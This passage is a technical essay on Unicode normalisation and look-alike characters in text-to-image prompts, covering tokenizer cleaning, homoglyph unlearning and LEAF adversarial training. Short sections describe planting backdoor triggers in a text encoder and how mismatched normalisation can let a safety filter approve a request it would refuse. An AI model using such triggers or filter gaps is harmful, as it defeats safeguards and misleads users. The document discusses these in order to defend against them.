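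A language model can also do the conversion. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes using one to translate English documents into 12 Indian languages spelled in Latin letters. When the model did this in one step, the output contained more made-up content and more leftover English than when it first translated into the native script and then transliterated. The two-step method also made it possible to check each transliteration against the native-script version, and a prompt normaliser could use the same check.

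Translation avoids some of the losses. It can turn νερό into "water", and it can distinguish "bridge" from "chopsticks" if the prompt gives enough context. DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 already do this when they revise prompts. But any mistake in interpreting the request carries over into the picture.

### Requests that normalisation damages

Even the milder methods can change what a user asked for. NFKC, for example, turns a request for 10² candles into one for 102. Removing accents does particular harm in Vietnamese, where marks distinguish vowels and tones. *Phở Hà Nội* is Hanoi's noodle soup and *phố Hà Nội* is a street in Hanoi, but without the marks both become "pho Ha Noi". An image generator would probably draw the soup, because "pho" is a common word for it in English captions.

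Partial replacement causes a different problem by mixing scripts within a word. If a look-alike table covers four of the six letters in Москва, the Russian name for Moscow, the result is "Mocквa", with Latin M, o, c and a but Cyrillic к and в. It looks almost unchanged to a reader, but the model receives a string that matches neither the Russian name nor the transliteration "Moskva".

Writers also choose characters for their appearance. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025) gives the example of a sentence with emojis in which the word "LOVE" is in decorative Unicode letters. A person would count eight items in the sentence, but three programs for analysing collections of text counted nine, 13 and 13. Di Cristofaro argues that the text a program works on should match both what the author wrote and what readers see. These aims conflict here, because replacing the decorative letters lets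 the program find the word but discards the author's styling. A linguist can store both versions, but an image generator usually works from only one. If a user asks for a poster with the word in decorative letters, replacing them removes part of the request.

### Should a script influence the picture?

Struppek and colleagues warn that filters would stop people from naming things in their own languages. They also question whether a general-purpose system should give everyone Western imagery by default. They argue that as long as the models are biased anyway, users can treat the influence of their own script as a feature.

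However, a stray letter is an unreliable way to control the pictures. Its effect varies between generators, as with ọ and the Korean ㅇ, and the user can't choose which features change. Struppek and colleagues themselves give the example of a tampered prompt that could make every picture of farmers at work show people with dark skin. If prompts that look the same always produced the same range of pictures, users could at least judge a prompt by reading it, and anyone who wanted Greek buildings could ask for them in words.

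Predictable output can still favour one culture. Urman and colleagues compared the revised versions of prompts that named a place with those of the same prompts without one, and scored the difference in meaning on a scale where 0 means no difference. The United States scored between 0.21 and 0.31 in the three systems, the lowest of all the places tested. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, reached 0.47. So when a prompt names no place, the revised version is closest to the one for the United States. Replacing every unusual letter with a Latin one would make the pictures predictable for everybody, but probably more familiar to Americans than to Finns. Naming a culture in the prompt has a drawback too, because the rewriting step tends to add clichés.

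Holtermann and colleagues think the language of a prompt should influence some pictures more than others. They say it may be appropriate for the language to affect a picture of the president's house, but a medieval knight should look the same in every language. They would like future systems to adjust to the type of prompt.

The language of a whole prompt can indicate what the user means. Someone who writes in Korean about "the president" probably means the president of South Korea. But language is an imperfect guide, because a Spanish prompt could come from Mexico, Spain or many other countries. A location setting that the user can see and change would be more reliable. A Korean letter inside the English word "of" is much weaker evidence. A few users may have put it there to influence the picture, but a switch that turns normalisation off would let them do so without exposing everyone else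 to the effect.

### Rewriting only words that mix scripts

One compromise is to repair only words that mix scripts, which keeps "a street in Αθήνα" intact. The program still has to decide which letters are out of place. It could check whether a look-alike table allows it to write the whole word in a single script, and convert the word only if exactly one script works:

| Word | Scripts that work | Result |
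|---|---|---|
| Вen, with a Cyrillic В | Latin | Ben |
| Мoсква, with a Latin o | Cyrillic | Москва |
| iPhone'ом, Russian for "with an iPhone" | neither | unchanged |
| сop, with a Cyrillic с | both | depends on the neighbouring words |

The third row matters because many people mix scripts within words every day. Korean writers, for example, attach particles to Latin names, as in "BTS의" ("of BTS"). A simpler rule that replaced every look-alike in a mixed word would damage the Russian ending of iPhone'ом by changing its о but not its м.

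The compromise misses whatever a word-by-word script check misses, including letters that stand alone, such as the Greek Α in the city prompt. Struppek and colleagues also used standalone characters to measure the effect on Stable Diffusion, so the rule would have prevented none of the shift they measured.

A developer could add a rule that replaces single look-alike letters between Latin words. This would repair the city prompt, but single Greek letters are also common in science. The rule would change "α particle tracks in a cloud chamber" to "a particle tracks in a cloud chamber", which is still grammatical English, so neither a spelling checker nor a quick glance would reveal the change. No published study appears to have tried either rule on an image generator. A useful test would include both prompts from people who mix scripts deliberately and prompts in which someone has swapped letters.

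## Where normalisation is applied: tokenizer, training data or incoming prompt

After choosing a set of normalisation rules, a developer can apply them to each incoming prompt with a separate program, build them into the tokenizer as its first step, or use them to clean the captions before training the model. Many tokenizers already clean text to some extent, so a new normaliser has to work with their existing rules.

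### What CLIP's tokenizer already changes

CLIP's tokenizer cleans every prompt before splitting it into tokens. It repairs damaged text with the Python library ftfy, decodes HTML character codes (such as "&eacute;" for é), and reduces every run of spaces or line breaks to a single space. Several projects have copied the code, including onedl-mmsegmentation, a toolkit for dividing images into labelled regions. After these cleaning steps, the version in Towhee, a library that includes a CLIP-based model for video, converts the text to lower case and then to UTF-8 bytes.

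Most of the character changes come from ftfy, whose documentation page *“Fixer” functions* describes the repairs. One replaces full-width letters with ordinary ones, and another splits ligatures such as ﬁ into separate letters. By default, ftfy also straightens curly quotation marks and converts the text to NFC, which merges the three encodings of Å. It has no look-alike table, so it doesn't change any of the five characters that Struppek and colleagues inserted into prompts for Stable Diffusion. It also leaves mathematical letters such as 𝐇 unchanged.

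The library deletes the invisible byte order mark U+FEFF, which some programs put at the start of a file, but deliberately keeps invisible joiners, non-joiners and the marks that control text direction, since these affect how text looks. The zero-width space, U+200B, isn't on the documentation's list of characters to remove, and Python doesn't count it as whitespace, so it probably reaches the model. An "of" with a zero-width space inside no longer matches the token for "of". CLIP's text encoder also has only 77 positions for tokens, according to Hugging Face's *CLIP* documentation, so a few dozen invisible characters could leave no space for the end of a prompt.

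Decoding HTML codes can introduce look-alike characters after a look-alike table has run. Suppose a user copies "&Alpha; city in bright sunshine" from a web page's source code. The text contains only basic English characters, so a table that runs before the tokenizer changes nothing. The tokenizer then decodes "&Alpha;" into a Greek Α, which goes on to the encoder. A normaliser for CLIP should therefore decode these codes first, or run inside the tokenizer, after the decoding but before the conversion to lower case. CLIP's code decodes twice, so a normaliser that decodes first would have to do the same to catch nested codes.

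CLIP's own cleaning also causes wrong merges. "A photo of Turkey" and "a photo of turkey" become the same string, so the encoder can't use the capital letter to tell the country from the bird. A similar mistake occurs with HTML codes. In an example from its documentation, ftfy leaves "this&not that" unchanged because the missing semicolon suggests that the writer didn't intend a code. But CLIP's tokenizer then calls Python's standard decoding function, which turns the text into "this¬ that".

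Two programs that run the same model can also clean text differently. Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, has its own version of CLIP's tokenizer, based on its own library. If a developer switches from one version to the other, full-width letters may no longer be converted to ordinary ones.

### Other encoders

SigLIP is Google's counterpart to CLIP and also learns from pairs of images and captions. NVIDIA's *siglip2 adaptor* includes a text-cleaning function copied from Google's code. It converts text to lower case, replaces underscores with spaces and deletes basic English punctuation. Deleted punctuation leaves no space, so "10-12 candles" becomes "1012 candles" and "a 1.5-litre bottle" becomes "a 15litre bottle". Developers can switch this cleaning on or off in Keras' *siglip preprocessor*, so two programs using the same SigLIP weights may give the model different text.

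Newer models also use this kind of cleaning. Meta's SAM 3 finds objects in pictures from a written description. The code for this model in Ultralytics' *tokenizer ve* uses lower-case cleaning by default.

T5's tokenizer comes from the SentencePiece library, whose default normalisation rules are a variant of NFKC with additional rules for spaces. They change a full-width Ａ to an ordinary A and a zero-width space to a normal space. An "of" with a zero-width space inside therefore becomes "o f", which leaves the word split.

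Hugging Face's *Tokenizers documentation* describes the normaliser as an optional first stage of the tokenizer. Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* shows that the normaliser for Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, has a single replacement step, which marks the spaces between words. Qwen's tokenizers, at least in the Qwen2 and Qwen3 families, apply NFC.

These rules would have the following effects on three test characters:

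| Cleaning rules | Full-width Ａ | Cyrillic а | Zero-width space |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's original tokenizer | ordinary a | no change | no change |
| SigLIP's text cleaning | full-width ａ | no change | no change |
| SentencePiece defaults, as for T5 | ordinary A | no change | ordinary space |
| Gemma 3 270M | no change | no change | no change |
| Qwen2 and Qwen3 | no change | no change | no change |

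The SigLIP row covers only the cleaning function, and the tokenizer that runs after it may change the text further. The entries come from documentation, code and known defaults, but a developer can check a particular tokenizer in a minute by encoding the ordinary and unusual characters and comparing the token IDs.

None of the rules changes the Cyrillic а, so anyone who wants to remove stray Cyrillic letters from English prompts has to add a normaliser.

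### One string for every component

An image service often passes a prompt through several programs. A safety filter checks whether the request is allowed, a language model may rewrite it, and one or more text encoders process the result. If each program normalises the text differently, the string the filter checks may differ from the one used to generate the image.

Suppose a service normalises each prompt separately for the filter that checks it and the generator that then draws the image. The filter's approval is useful only if both normalised versions mean the same thing. For instance, a filter that converts every Cyrillic look-alike to Latin would check a Russian request for a photo of сор ("litter") as if it were a request for a "cop", while the generator would draw litter. Such differences can also let a filter approve a request that it would otherwise have refused.

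The simplest solution is to normalise the prompt once, on arrival, and pass the same string to every component. This step should include any changes that the generator's tokenizer would make later, such as decoding HTML codes and replacing full-width letters. If a language model rewrites the prompt, the service should normalise and check the new version too, because the model may introduce unusual characters.

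The text encoders within one generator can clean the prompt differently. Stable Diffusion 3, for example, has two CLIP-type encoders, which process "Turkey" in lowercase, and a T5 encoder, which keeps the capital T and may be able to tell that the user meant the country. The developers trained the generator with these differences in place, so removing them afterwards could do more harm than good.

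Hugging Face's tokenizers also record which characters in the original text correspond to those in the normalised version, and use this alignment to map tokens back to the input. An interface could use it to underline the characters that normalisation changed, which would help a user notice that a Greek α in a physics prompt has become an a.

### Restoring the prompt exactly

Suppose the original prompt p is "A photo of an actress", and someone replaces the o in "of" with the Korean ㅇ to produce q. If the normaliser changes q back to p and leaves p alone, so that N(q) = N(p) = p, the generator receives the same string for both. The same seed then gives the same picture, provided that no other step adds randomness. The Korean letter would have no effect, and the numerator of Relative Bias, which compares the two pictures, would be zero for this pair.

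Struppek and colleagues proposed mapping look-alike characters to ordinary ones but did not test this. For prompts that the normaliser restores exactly, a test would only confirm that the generator draws the same picture from the same input. A more useful experiment would measure how often a normaliser restores altered prompts exactly and how often it damages deliberate uses of other scripts.

To restore the original text exactly, a look-alike table must map each foreign character to the letter it replaced, in the right case. If the table maps the ㅇ in "ㅇf" to a capital O, the result is "Of", which CLIP's tokenizer would convert to "of" but T5's would not. Mapping ㅇ to the digit 0 would give "0f" with either tokenizer. Even the right Latin letter can fail to restore the prompt when the foreign character was added rather than substituted. Struppek and colleagues compared prompts such as "A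 small town" with versions like "A small ο town", which contains a Greek ο. A look-alike table turns the second prompt into "A small o town", leaving the extra letter in place.

The picture could therefore still differ slightly from the one for "A small town", and Relative Bias is certain to be exactly zero only for replacements like the one in "of".

Some systems don't let the user set a seed, as with DALL-E 2's interface when Struppek and colleagues tested it, and some use a language model that rewrites the prompt with some randomness. In these systems, normalisation removes the influence of the Korean letter, but the same prompt can still produce different pictures.

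The correlation stays in the weights, so any character missing from the table can still trigger it. The ㅇ itself can also trigger it when another program uses the encoder without the normaliser. This is likely with open models because developers often combine the weights with their own code. However, leaving the weights unchanged preserves whatever the model has learned about prompts written entirely in Korean.

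### Triggers that someone has planted

An attacker can also create such a correlation deliberately by modifying the text encoder. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek et al., 2022) showed that a modified encoder can control image generation. The attacker chooses both the trigger and the result, so the image need not have anything to do with the letter's script.

If the trigger is a look-alike and the normaliser replaces it with the usual letter, the planted link has no effect on that prompt, even if the developer doesn't know what the attacker linked to the character. But the attacker may have chosen a trigger that the table leaves unchanged, such as an ordinary word, and the encoder remains compromised either way.

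A tokenizer is often downloaded with the model, and its files can include the normalisation rules. Someone who has tampered with the encoder could change those rules too. A developer who wants protection from planted triggers should therefore use a normaliser from another source and run it before the downloaded tokenizer.

### An experiment on where to normalise

Normalising the training captions might be more thorough than normalising prompts, since a model can't learn to associate Greek buildings with a letter that never occurs in its training data. No published study appears to have compared the two in an image generator. The closest comparison is a text-only study, *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested a detector that classifies English text as written by a person or an AI system.

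The researchers trained the detector on about 1.55 million texts, a third of them from the benchmark RAID, which contains texts in their original form and in eleven altered versions. The alterations include paraphrasing, misspellings, look-alike characters and zero-width spaces. Altered versions keep the original's label, so a human-written text with Cyrillic letters inserted is still labelled human.

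The normaliser replaces look-alikes using a short table, converts typographic symbols such as curly quotation marks to plain ones, and removes accents. It then deletes every invisible character that Unicode classes as a format character, including joiners, and merges repeated spaces. These rules would damage Vietnamese, Persian and many emoji, but the experiment used only English text.

Mady and colleagues tested all eight combinations of three choices: whether to normalise the training text, whether to normalise the texts being judged, and whether to give the detector 30 additional measured features, such as vocabulary statistics. They submitted the results for all eight to RAID's hidden test, which contains 672,000 texts whose labels they never saw. The additional features lowered the detection rate under every normalisation setting, so the table shows only the four configurations without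 them.

| Training text | Text to be judged | AI texts detected, all versions | AI texts detected, unaltered only |
|---|---|---|---|
| normalised | normalised | 94.52% | 95.44% |
| normalised | raw | 79.48% | 95.28% |
| raw | raw | 93.78% | 97.17% |
| raw | normalised | 96.57% | 96.98% |

These figures are for a threshold at which the detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts as AI-written. The four configurations are less than two points apart on unaltered texts. The second configuration fails on altered texts because they contain unusual characters of the kinds that normalisation removes, and its training text contained none.

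### Why normalising removed training examples

Three of RAID's alterations change only characters: look-alikes, zero-width spaces and extra whitespace. The normaliser turns each of these versions back into the original, and the researchers' program then discards the duplicates. In a sample of 1,892 rows from RAID, 1,223 distinct texts remained after normalisation, a loss of 35.4%. The detector therefore lost the examples from which it could have learned that such characters don't indicate who wrote a text.

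When Mady and colleagues gave raw text to a detector trained on normalised text, it detected only 11.05% of the AI-written texts with look-alike characters and 1.12% of those with zero-width spaces. If all twelve versions of the texts (the original and eleven alterations) are equally common in the test, these two failures lower the overall detection rate by about 15 points, which accounts for nearly all of the 15.8-point gap between its results on all texts and on unaltered ones.

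Training on raw text raised the two rates to 85.78% and 73.80%, so the detector had partly learned to ignore the altered characters. Also normalising the texts to be judged raised both rates to 96.98%, the same as for unaltered texts. The figures match because normalisation restores the altered texts exactly, so the detector receives the original text in all three cases.

Normalisation made little difference to the other ten versions, so its benefit is narrow. This is expected for paraphrases and synonyms, which contain no unusual characters. The same two weaknesses appeared in Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that uses a different tokenizer and wasn't trained on labelled examples, so they aren't peculiar to DeBERTa.

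The smaller differences in the table are less certain. Mady and colleagues trained each configuration once. When they trained one configuration three times with different random seeds, the detection rates at the same threshold differed by up to 10.68 points. The researchers kept the source data and seed fixed across configurations, which should make comparisons between configurations more reliable than this, but they still describe differences of a few points as "indicative only".

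The 15-point loss from normalising only the training text is therefore convincing, particularly as its cause is clear. There is much weaker evidence that raw training text is better when the texts to be judged are normalised. The gain is only 2.05 points, and it shrinks to about half a point if the threshold allows 5% of human texts to be flagged. The configurations trained on normalised text also had roughly 35% fewer rows from RAID, so the experiment can't separate the effect of cleaner characters from that of less training data.

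On two other collections without character attacks, normalising the texts to be judged barely changed how well the detector separated human from AI text. This suggests that normalisation does little harm in English text detection, but it is weak evidence about image prompts, where an accent may be the only difference between the word for a soup and the word for a street.

### What carries over to image captions

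The danger of normalising only the training text probably carries over. If a developer replaced every Greek Α in the captions but passed prompts to the model unchanged, a Greek Α in a prompt would be a character the text encoder had never been trained on. Its vector would depend largely on random starting values or on fragments of other characters. The picture might no longer look Greek, but it could still change unpredictably. Captions and prompts therefore need the same normalisation rules.

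Training text and prompts can be normalised differently even when both are cleaned with the same library. NVIDIA's *modifiers.unicode_reformatter*, a tool for cleaning training text, calls ftfy, as CLIP's tokenizer does. By default, the tool leaves full-width letters unchanged and applies no Unicode normalisation form, whereas ftfy's own defaults convert those letters and apply a normalisation form. A developer who trained a model on text cleaned with this tool and then cleaned prompts with plain ftfy would apply different rules to each without noticing.

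The loss of 35.4% of the rows is unlikely to carry over to image-caption data, because it results from how RAID was built. Web captions seldom come in twelve versions of the same sentence. Two captions that become identical after normalisation usually belong to different pictures, so the picture-caption pairs remain distinct. A developer would lose many examples only if they removed duplicates by caption alone.

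The apparent advantage of training on raw text transfers even less well to image models. In RAID, an altered text has the same label as the original, so the detector learns that the alteration is irrelevant. But Greek letters in web captions occur mostly with pictures from Greece, so an image model learns to associate those letters with Greece.

Normalising captions can keep a model from learning a spurious correlation, as CLIP's treatment of full-width letters shows. If OpenAI used the published tokenizer during training, as seems likely, the model never received a full-width Latin letter. It therefore can't have learned to associate such letters with East Asian pictures, even though they occur mainly in East Asian text. This conclusion follows from the code, not from an experiment.

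Greek and Cyrillic letters are harder to handle, because most of them occur in legitimate text. Replacing every Greek look-alike in the captions would turn Αθήνα into something like "Aθήva", with a Latin A, v and a. An encoder could learn that this string means Athens if prompts were normalised in the same way. But the θ would remain Greek, and a stray θ in an English prompt could still act as a cue.

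A milder rule would repair only stray look-alikes in captions that are otherwise English. It would keep Αθήνα intact, but the main source of the correlation would remain, because thousands of Greek captions would still pair the Greek Α with pictures of Greece. Cleaning the captions therefore either damages legitimate Greek text or lets the encoder learn the association from it. Normalising prompts avoids this choice during training, although it still requires distinguishing stray letters from deliberate ones when a prompt arrives.

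Training on new captions is also expensive. Struppek and colleagues point out that a newly trained text encoder would almost certainly produce different vectors from the old one, so developers would have to retrain or at least adapt the image network as well. Correcting a mistake in the look-alike table would then mean repeating this training, while correcting one in a prompt normaliser takes only a software update.

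Developers who clean their captions should keep the originals and a record of the cleaning rules. In his work on text collections, Di Cristofaro warns that unnoticed mismatches between the source data and the processed text can make results unrepeatable. With both versions, a developer could also check whether the normaliser caused a change in the pictures.

An image model could still benefit from the feature of RAID that made raw training useful. A developer could pair each picture with its original English caption and with a copy of that caption containing a look-alike. Across many pairs, the look-alike would appear with all kinds of pictures, which would weaken its association with any one culture. The Greek captions could stay unchanged.

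## Training the text encoder to treat look-alikes as the same

A developer can also train an existing text encoder to produce nearly the same vectors for an English word whether it contains a Latin o or a Greek ο. The prompt and the image network stay unchanged, and the training needs only text. This seems to be the only kind of normalisation for which anyone has measured how much it reduces the cultural shift in an image generator.

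### Homoglyph unlearning

Struppek and colleagues call their version of this method homoglyph unlearning. It starts with two identical copies of CLIP's text encoder. One copy, the teacher E, stays fixed, while the other, the student E′, changes during training. If B is a batch of ordinary English prompts, H a set of look-alikes, and B(h) a separate batch for each look-alike h, the training minimises

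L = −(1/|B|) Σ S(E(z), E′(z)) − Σ over h in H of (1/|B(h)|) Σ S(E(z), E′(z ⊕ h)).

S is the cosine similarity, z is a prompt from the batch, and z ⊕ h is the same prompt with one Latin letter replaced by h.

The second term trains the student to unlearn the look-alike's effect. The teacher receives "A photo of an actress", the student receives the same prompt with a Korean ㅇ in place of the "o" in "of", and the loss falls as the student's vector turns towards the teacher's. The first term preserves the student's vectors for prompts without look-alikes. Without this term, training could shift those vectors too, and the image network would no longer process them correctly.

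At the start, the two copies are identical, so the first term is already at its minimum of −1 and only the second term contributes to weight updates. With five look-alikes, the minimum total is −6.

The idea for unlearning comes from the planted triggers in *Rickrolling the Artist*. To plant one, an attacker trains the encoder to give any prompt containing a certain character the vector of some other text. Unlearning uses much the same procedure, but the target is the vector of the same prompt written in Latin characters.

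Struppek and colleagues applied the method to the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.5, using the five look-alikes of o from their other experiments. They trained the encoder for 500 steps on English captions from the web, excluding any that already contained one of the five characters. Each step used 128 ordinary captions and, for each look-alike, another 128 in which it replaced one o. The total was 768 captions per step and 384,000 over the whole run, far fewer than in CLIP's original training.

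### What happened to the pictures

The training almost eliminated Relative Bias (the average gain in a picture's resemblance to the expected culture). Small effects remained, for example with ọ, the character that had shifted pictures of people the most. The researchers got a similar result with Stable Diffusion v1.4. Pictures from prompts with and without a look-alike could still differ in detail, but the differences no longer looked cultural.

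The training had a negligible effect on the quality of the generator's pictures, as measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of two sets of pictures and is lower when the sets are more alike. Between pictures generated from 10,000 English captions and 40,504 real photographs, it was 17.05 before the training and 17.22 afterwards.

This is direct evidence from a multimodal model, because the researchers measured the generated pictures. They tested the encoder on the same five characters they had trained it on, but placed them differently. In training, the look-alike replaced an o already in the caption, while the test prompts included it as an extra character, as in "A small ο town". So the encoder had learned to discount the character in a new position, but the experiment doesn't show how it would treat a character it wasn't trained on.

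The Greek Α in "Α city in bright sunshine" was not among the five. CLIP gives characters from the same script similar vectors, so unlearning the omicron might also weaken the effect of the alpha. That would help with this prompt, but the change could then also spread to ordinary Greek words.

The training does not protect such words, because the first term of the loss covers only English captions. It can therefore change the student's vector for μουσείο, the Greek for "museum", which contains two omicrons. The FID test would not detect this damage because its captions were also English. A developer could add Greek, Russian, Arabic and Korean captions to the batch B to train the student to match the teacher's vectors for them too, though Struppek and colleagues did not try this.

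### Searching for the most damaging edit

Homoglyph unlearning needs a list of characters, like a look-alike table. LEAF, the method in *Robustness in Both Domains*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, instead searches for harmful edits during training. It also has a fixed teacher and a student that starts as a copy. For captions x with altered versions x′, it minimises

Σ over x of max over x′ of ‖E(x) − E′(x′)‖².

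The maximum covers all versions x′ that are at most k edits away from x, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. The student therefore trains on the worst version the search can find. The loss has no separate term for unaltered captions, but if the worst version stays close to the teacher's vector, the original should too.

Finding the true maximum would take too long. A caption of 50 characters has 101 places for an edit, counting the gaps between characters and at both ends. With the 95 printable characters of an English keyboard, plus deletion, there are up to 9,696 possible single edits. LEAF takes a shortcut in two steps:

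1. It picks 50 places at random, puts a space in each of them in turn, and keeps the place where the space moves the student's vector furthest from the teacher's.
2. It tries 50 random characters in that place and keeps the most damaging one.

This search takes 100 trials per caption, regardless of the caption's length. On a small CLIP model, it took 3.2 seconds for 128 captions, while a more thorough search took 118 seconds. Accuracy on attacked text after training was nearly the same with both searches, at 59.8% and 60.2%.

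A single edit can also produce a different word. Without further rules, the search turned "bear" into "beer", "stop" into "shop" and "bananas" into "bandanas". Training the student to ignore such edits would teach it to treat different words as the same. LEAF therefore accepts an edit only if the altered caption contains fewer English dictionary words than the original, so "bear" may become "bezr" but not "beer". The dictionary lacks some words, so "surf" could still become "smurf".

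The dictionary rule matters a great deal for the CLIP model ViT-L/14, which supplies the text encoder for Stable Diffusion v1.5. The researchers tested how accurately the model identified objects in photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, by comparing each photograph with the text vectors of the possible labels. Accuracy was 74.7% before LEAF training, 72.6% after training with the rule, and 65.5% after training without it. The labels' vectors had moved closer together, which makes different objects harder to distinguish. Training without the rule did give slightly better accuracy on attacked news texts, 66.3% instead of 63.2%. Jones and colleagues had described the same conflict between stability and fidelity in their word clusters.

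### How well LEAF works

The table shows the main results. The first two tasks use ViT-L/14. In the news task, the model classifies a text by choosing the most similar of four pictures, which stand for world politics, sport, business and science. In the retrieval task, it has to find the photograph that belongs to a caption. CLIPScore measures how well a generated picture matches the original caption.

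| Task | Characters changed | Ordinary text encoder | LEAF text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, correct topic | 0 | 78.7% | 78.0% |
| News, correct topic | 1 | 44.5% | 63.2% |
| Retrieval, right photograph ranked first | 0 | 49.1% | 48.7% |
| Retrieval, right photograph ranked first | 1 | 37.3% | 45.1% |
| Retrieval, right photograph ranked first | 2 | 30.7% | 40.2% |
| Pictures from SDXL, CLIPScore | 0 | 31.90 | 31.80 |
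| Pictures from SDXL, CLIPScore | 1 | 28.33 | 29.37 |
| Pictures from SDXL, CLIPScore | 2 | 24.65 | 27.14 |

Both columns of the news task use an image encoder that the researchers trained to resist altered pictures, so only the text encoder differs. With an ordinary image encoder, the gain was similar, from 44.7% to 60.1%. In the retrieval task, the last column also uses the more resistant image encoder, so the difference may not come entirely from the text encoder.

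About half of the gain in the news task doesn't depend on the search. Training the student on random edits that passed the dictionary rule raised accuracy on attacked text from 44.5% to 54.4%. A developer with little computing power could get much of the benefit that way.

The improvement is smaller in image generation. One changed character lowered SDXL's score by 3.6 points with the ordinary encoders and by 2.4 points with LEAF. Stable Diffusion v1.5 scored only 0.43 points higher with LEAF after one change (27.96 against 27.53), but 2.27 points higher after two. Some individual failures were much worse than these averages suggest. Given a caption about a grizzly bear with two characters changed, Stable Diffusion v1.5 with its ordinary encoder drew a footballer. Two changes also raised the share of its images that triggered the unsafe-content filter from 0.64% to 2.16%, compared with 0.62%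 after two changes with LEAF.

The loss in performance on unaltered text is small in the table but varies between models. For the larger ViT-g/14, retrieval of the right photograph fell from 60.6% to 56.0%, again with both encoders replaced.

Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, tested a LEAF encoder independently. They point out that the symbols and digits in LEAF's training edits are unlike what people normally type, so they altered 190 English video search queries with everyday changes, such as typing errors, different capitals and punctuation. They then compared how the search ranked about a million frames for each altered query and for the original. The LEAF encoder's rankings were significantly more stable than those of the standard encoders, so its training helps with ordinary mistakes too. But its rankings still changed, especially after rephrasing.

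### Whether LEAF covers look-alikes

None of these experiments shows that LEAF would stop a Greek letter from producing Greek buildings. The altered captions printed in *Robustness in Both Domains* contain English letters, digits and common punctuation, as in "griezly" and "g?rass". The evaluation used Charmer, an attack developed for text-only models in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024). In that paper's tests, Charmer could use only characters that already occurred in the data, to avoid unfamiliar ones. If the LEAF evaluation followed the same rule, a Greek or Korean look-alike could appear only if the English captions and news texts already contained one.

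The LEAF paper does not measure cultural bias either, and CLIPScore would be a poor way to detect it. For the prompt "A city in bright sunshine", the score falls if the image no longer shows a city, but a picture of Athens still matches the prompt well.

LEAF might still weaken the effect of a look-alike. A student that has learned to recover "of" from "#f" relies more on the surrounding text, and that could help with "οf" too. But the Greek letter also pulls the vector towards Greece, whereas a # has no particular link to a country. It is not known whether the surrounding text would outweigh that pull, but testing this would take little work, since the LEAF encoders are public and the prompts for Relative Bias are published. A developer could also combine the two methods by adding look-alikes to the characters that the search can choose from.

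### Multilingual training

Struppek and colleagues also suggest training text encoders on many languages from the start. They expect this to produce more stable vectors for non-Latin characters, because the training data would include them in ordinary sentences and not just as rare exceptions in English text. To test this, they repeated WEAT, which measures associations between letters and words for cultures, on a multilingual version of CLIP trained on data from a hundred languages.

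| Letters | Effect size d, CLIP | Effect size d, multilingual CLIP | p-value, multilingual CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 1.81 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Cyrillic | 1.86 | −0.46 | 0.81 |
| Arabic | 1.81 | −0.24 | 0.67 |
| Korean | 1.61 | −0.23 | 0.66 |
| African | 1.07 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

None of the associations in the multilingual encoder is statistically significant, but this doesn't prove that they don't exist. A p-value of 0.42 means that chance alone would produce a positive association at least this strong 42% of the time, so the data are compatible with either no association or a modest one.

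The test is too small to detect modest associations reliably. With so few words in each set, d has to reach about 0.9, by a rough calculation, to be significant at the 5% level, so an encoder with a true effect of 0.5 would usually pass as unbiased. The result for African letters is the least reassuring, since d is still 0.40 and the test used only five of these letters, compared with ten from each of the other scripts.

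The drop from CLIP's values is more convincing than the lack of significance. For Greek, d fell from 1.81 to 0.11, and it also fell by a large amount for the other scripts. Something about the multilingual encoder clearly weakens the link. The languages alone may not explain this, because the encoder is built on the language model XLM-R and therefore also has a different architecture and tokenizer.

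A low d also doesn't guarantee unbiased pictures, as the mismatch for Cyrillic in CLIP showed, and Struppek and colleagues did not generate pictures with the multilingual encoder. The closest evidence comes from Holtermann and colleagues' comparison, where AltDiffusion, which also uses XLM-R, did well. However, that comparison did not include stray letters.

Tran and Rossetto's video search adds a reason for caution. They included a multilingual CLIP model, again with an XLM-R text encoder, and its rankings were more stable than those of most other models. But they also calculated a brittleness index, which relates the change in the ranking to how far the edit moved the query's vector:

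brittleness = log(instability × average distance between queries / distance moved by the edit).

Suppose a full stop moves a query's vector by a hundredth of the average distance between two queries, and the instability is 0.3 on a scale from 0 (identical rankings) to 1. The ratio inside the logarithm is then 30, which indicates an overreaction to a tiny movement. The multilingual model was notably more brittle than the others. If an image generator reacted in the same way, a small remaining association with a script could still matter. All the queries were in English, so the test doesn't cover the languages for which a multilingual encoder is most useful.

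### Learned mapping compared with string mapping

Training can make the vectors of two variants similar, but only a normaliser guarantees that they are equal. This is the main advantage of changing the string, and the search experiment also illustrates it. Most of the models convert queries to lower case before encoding them, and these models gave identical rankings for the upper-case and lower-case versions of a query. Adding a full stop to the end of a query, which means just as little, did change the rankings. After LEAF training, the worst edits that Charmer found for news texts still moved the vector of ViT-L/14, although the average squared distance fell from 82.6 to 41.7. Even unaltered texts moved by 6.8.

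However, a normaliser's guarantee covers only the changes its rules allow for. Abad Rocamora and colleagues showed this by testing the word clusters of Jones and colleagues on film reviews, without images. Attacks succeeded on 0.96% of the reviews when they respected the restrictions the clusters were designed for, but on 98.09% when they could also use characters other than lower-case English letters. They then trained the language model BERT on attacked reviews, much as LEAF does with captions. This reduced the success of single-edit attacks from 64.0% to 20.3%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 92.4% to 87.2%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for the clusters, where the attack could make up to ten edits, but they suggest that a trained model fails more gradually than a fixed set of rules. Similarly, a LEAF encoder trained on single edits also did better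 than the ordinary encoder after two to five edits.

For look-alikes from other scripts, this advantage is still hypothetical, because nobody has measured whether a trained encoder handles a look-alike that was absent from its training. Adding a new one means another round of training, after which every user has to download new weights. Covering many characters would also make unlearning take more computation. With a batch of 128 captions for each of the 613 look-alikes in the curated list, every step would involve more than 78,000 captions instead of 768, so a developer would have to train on a few characters at a time.

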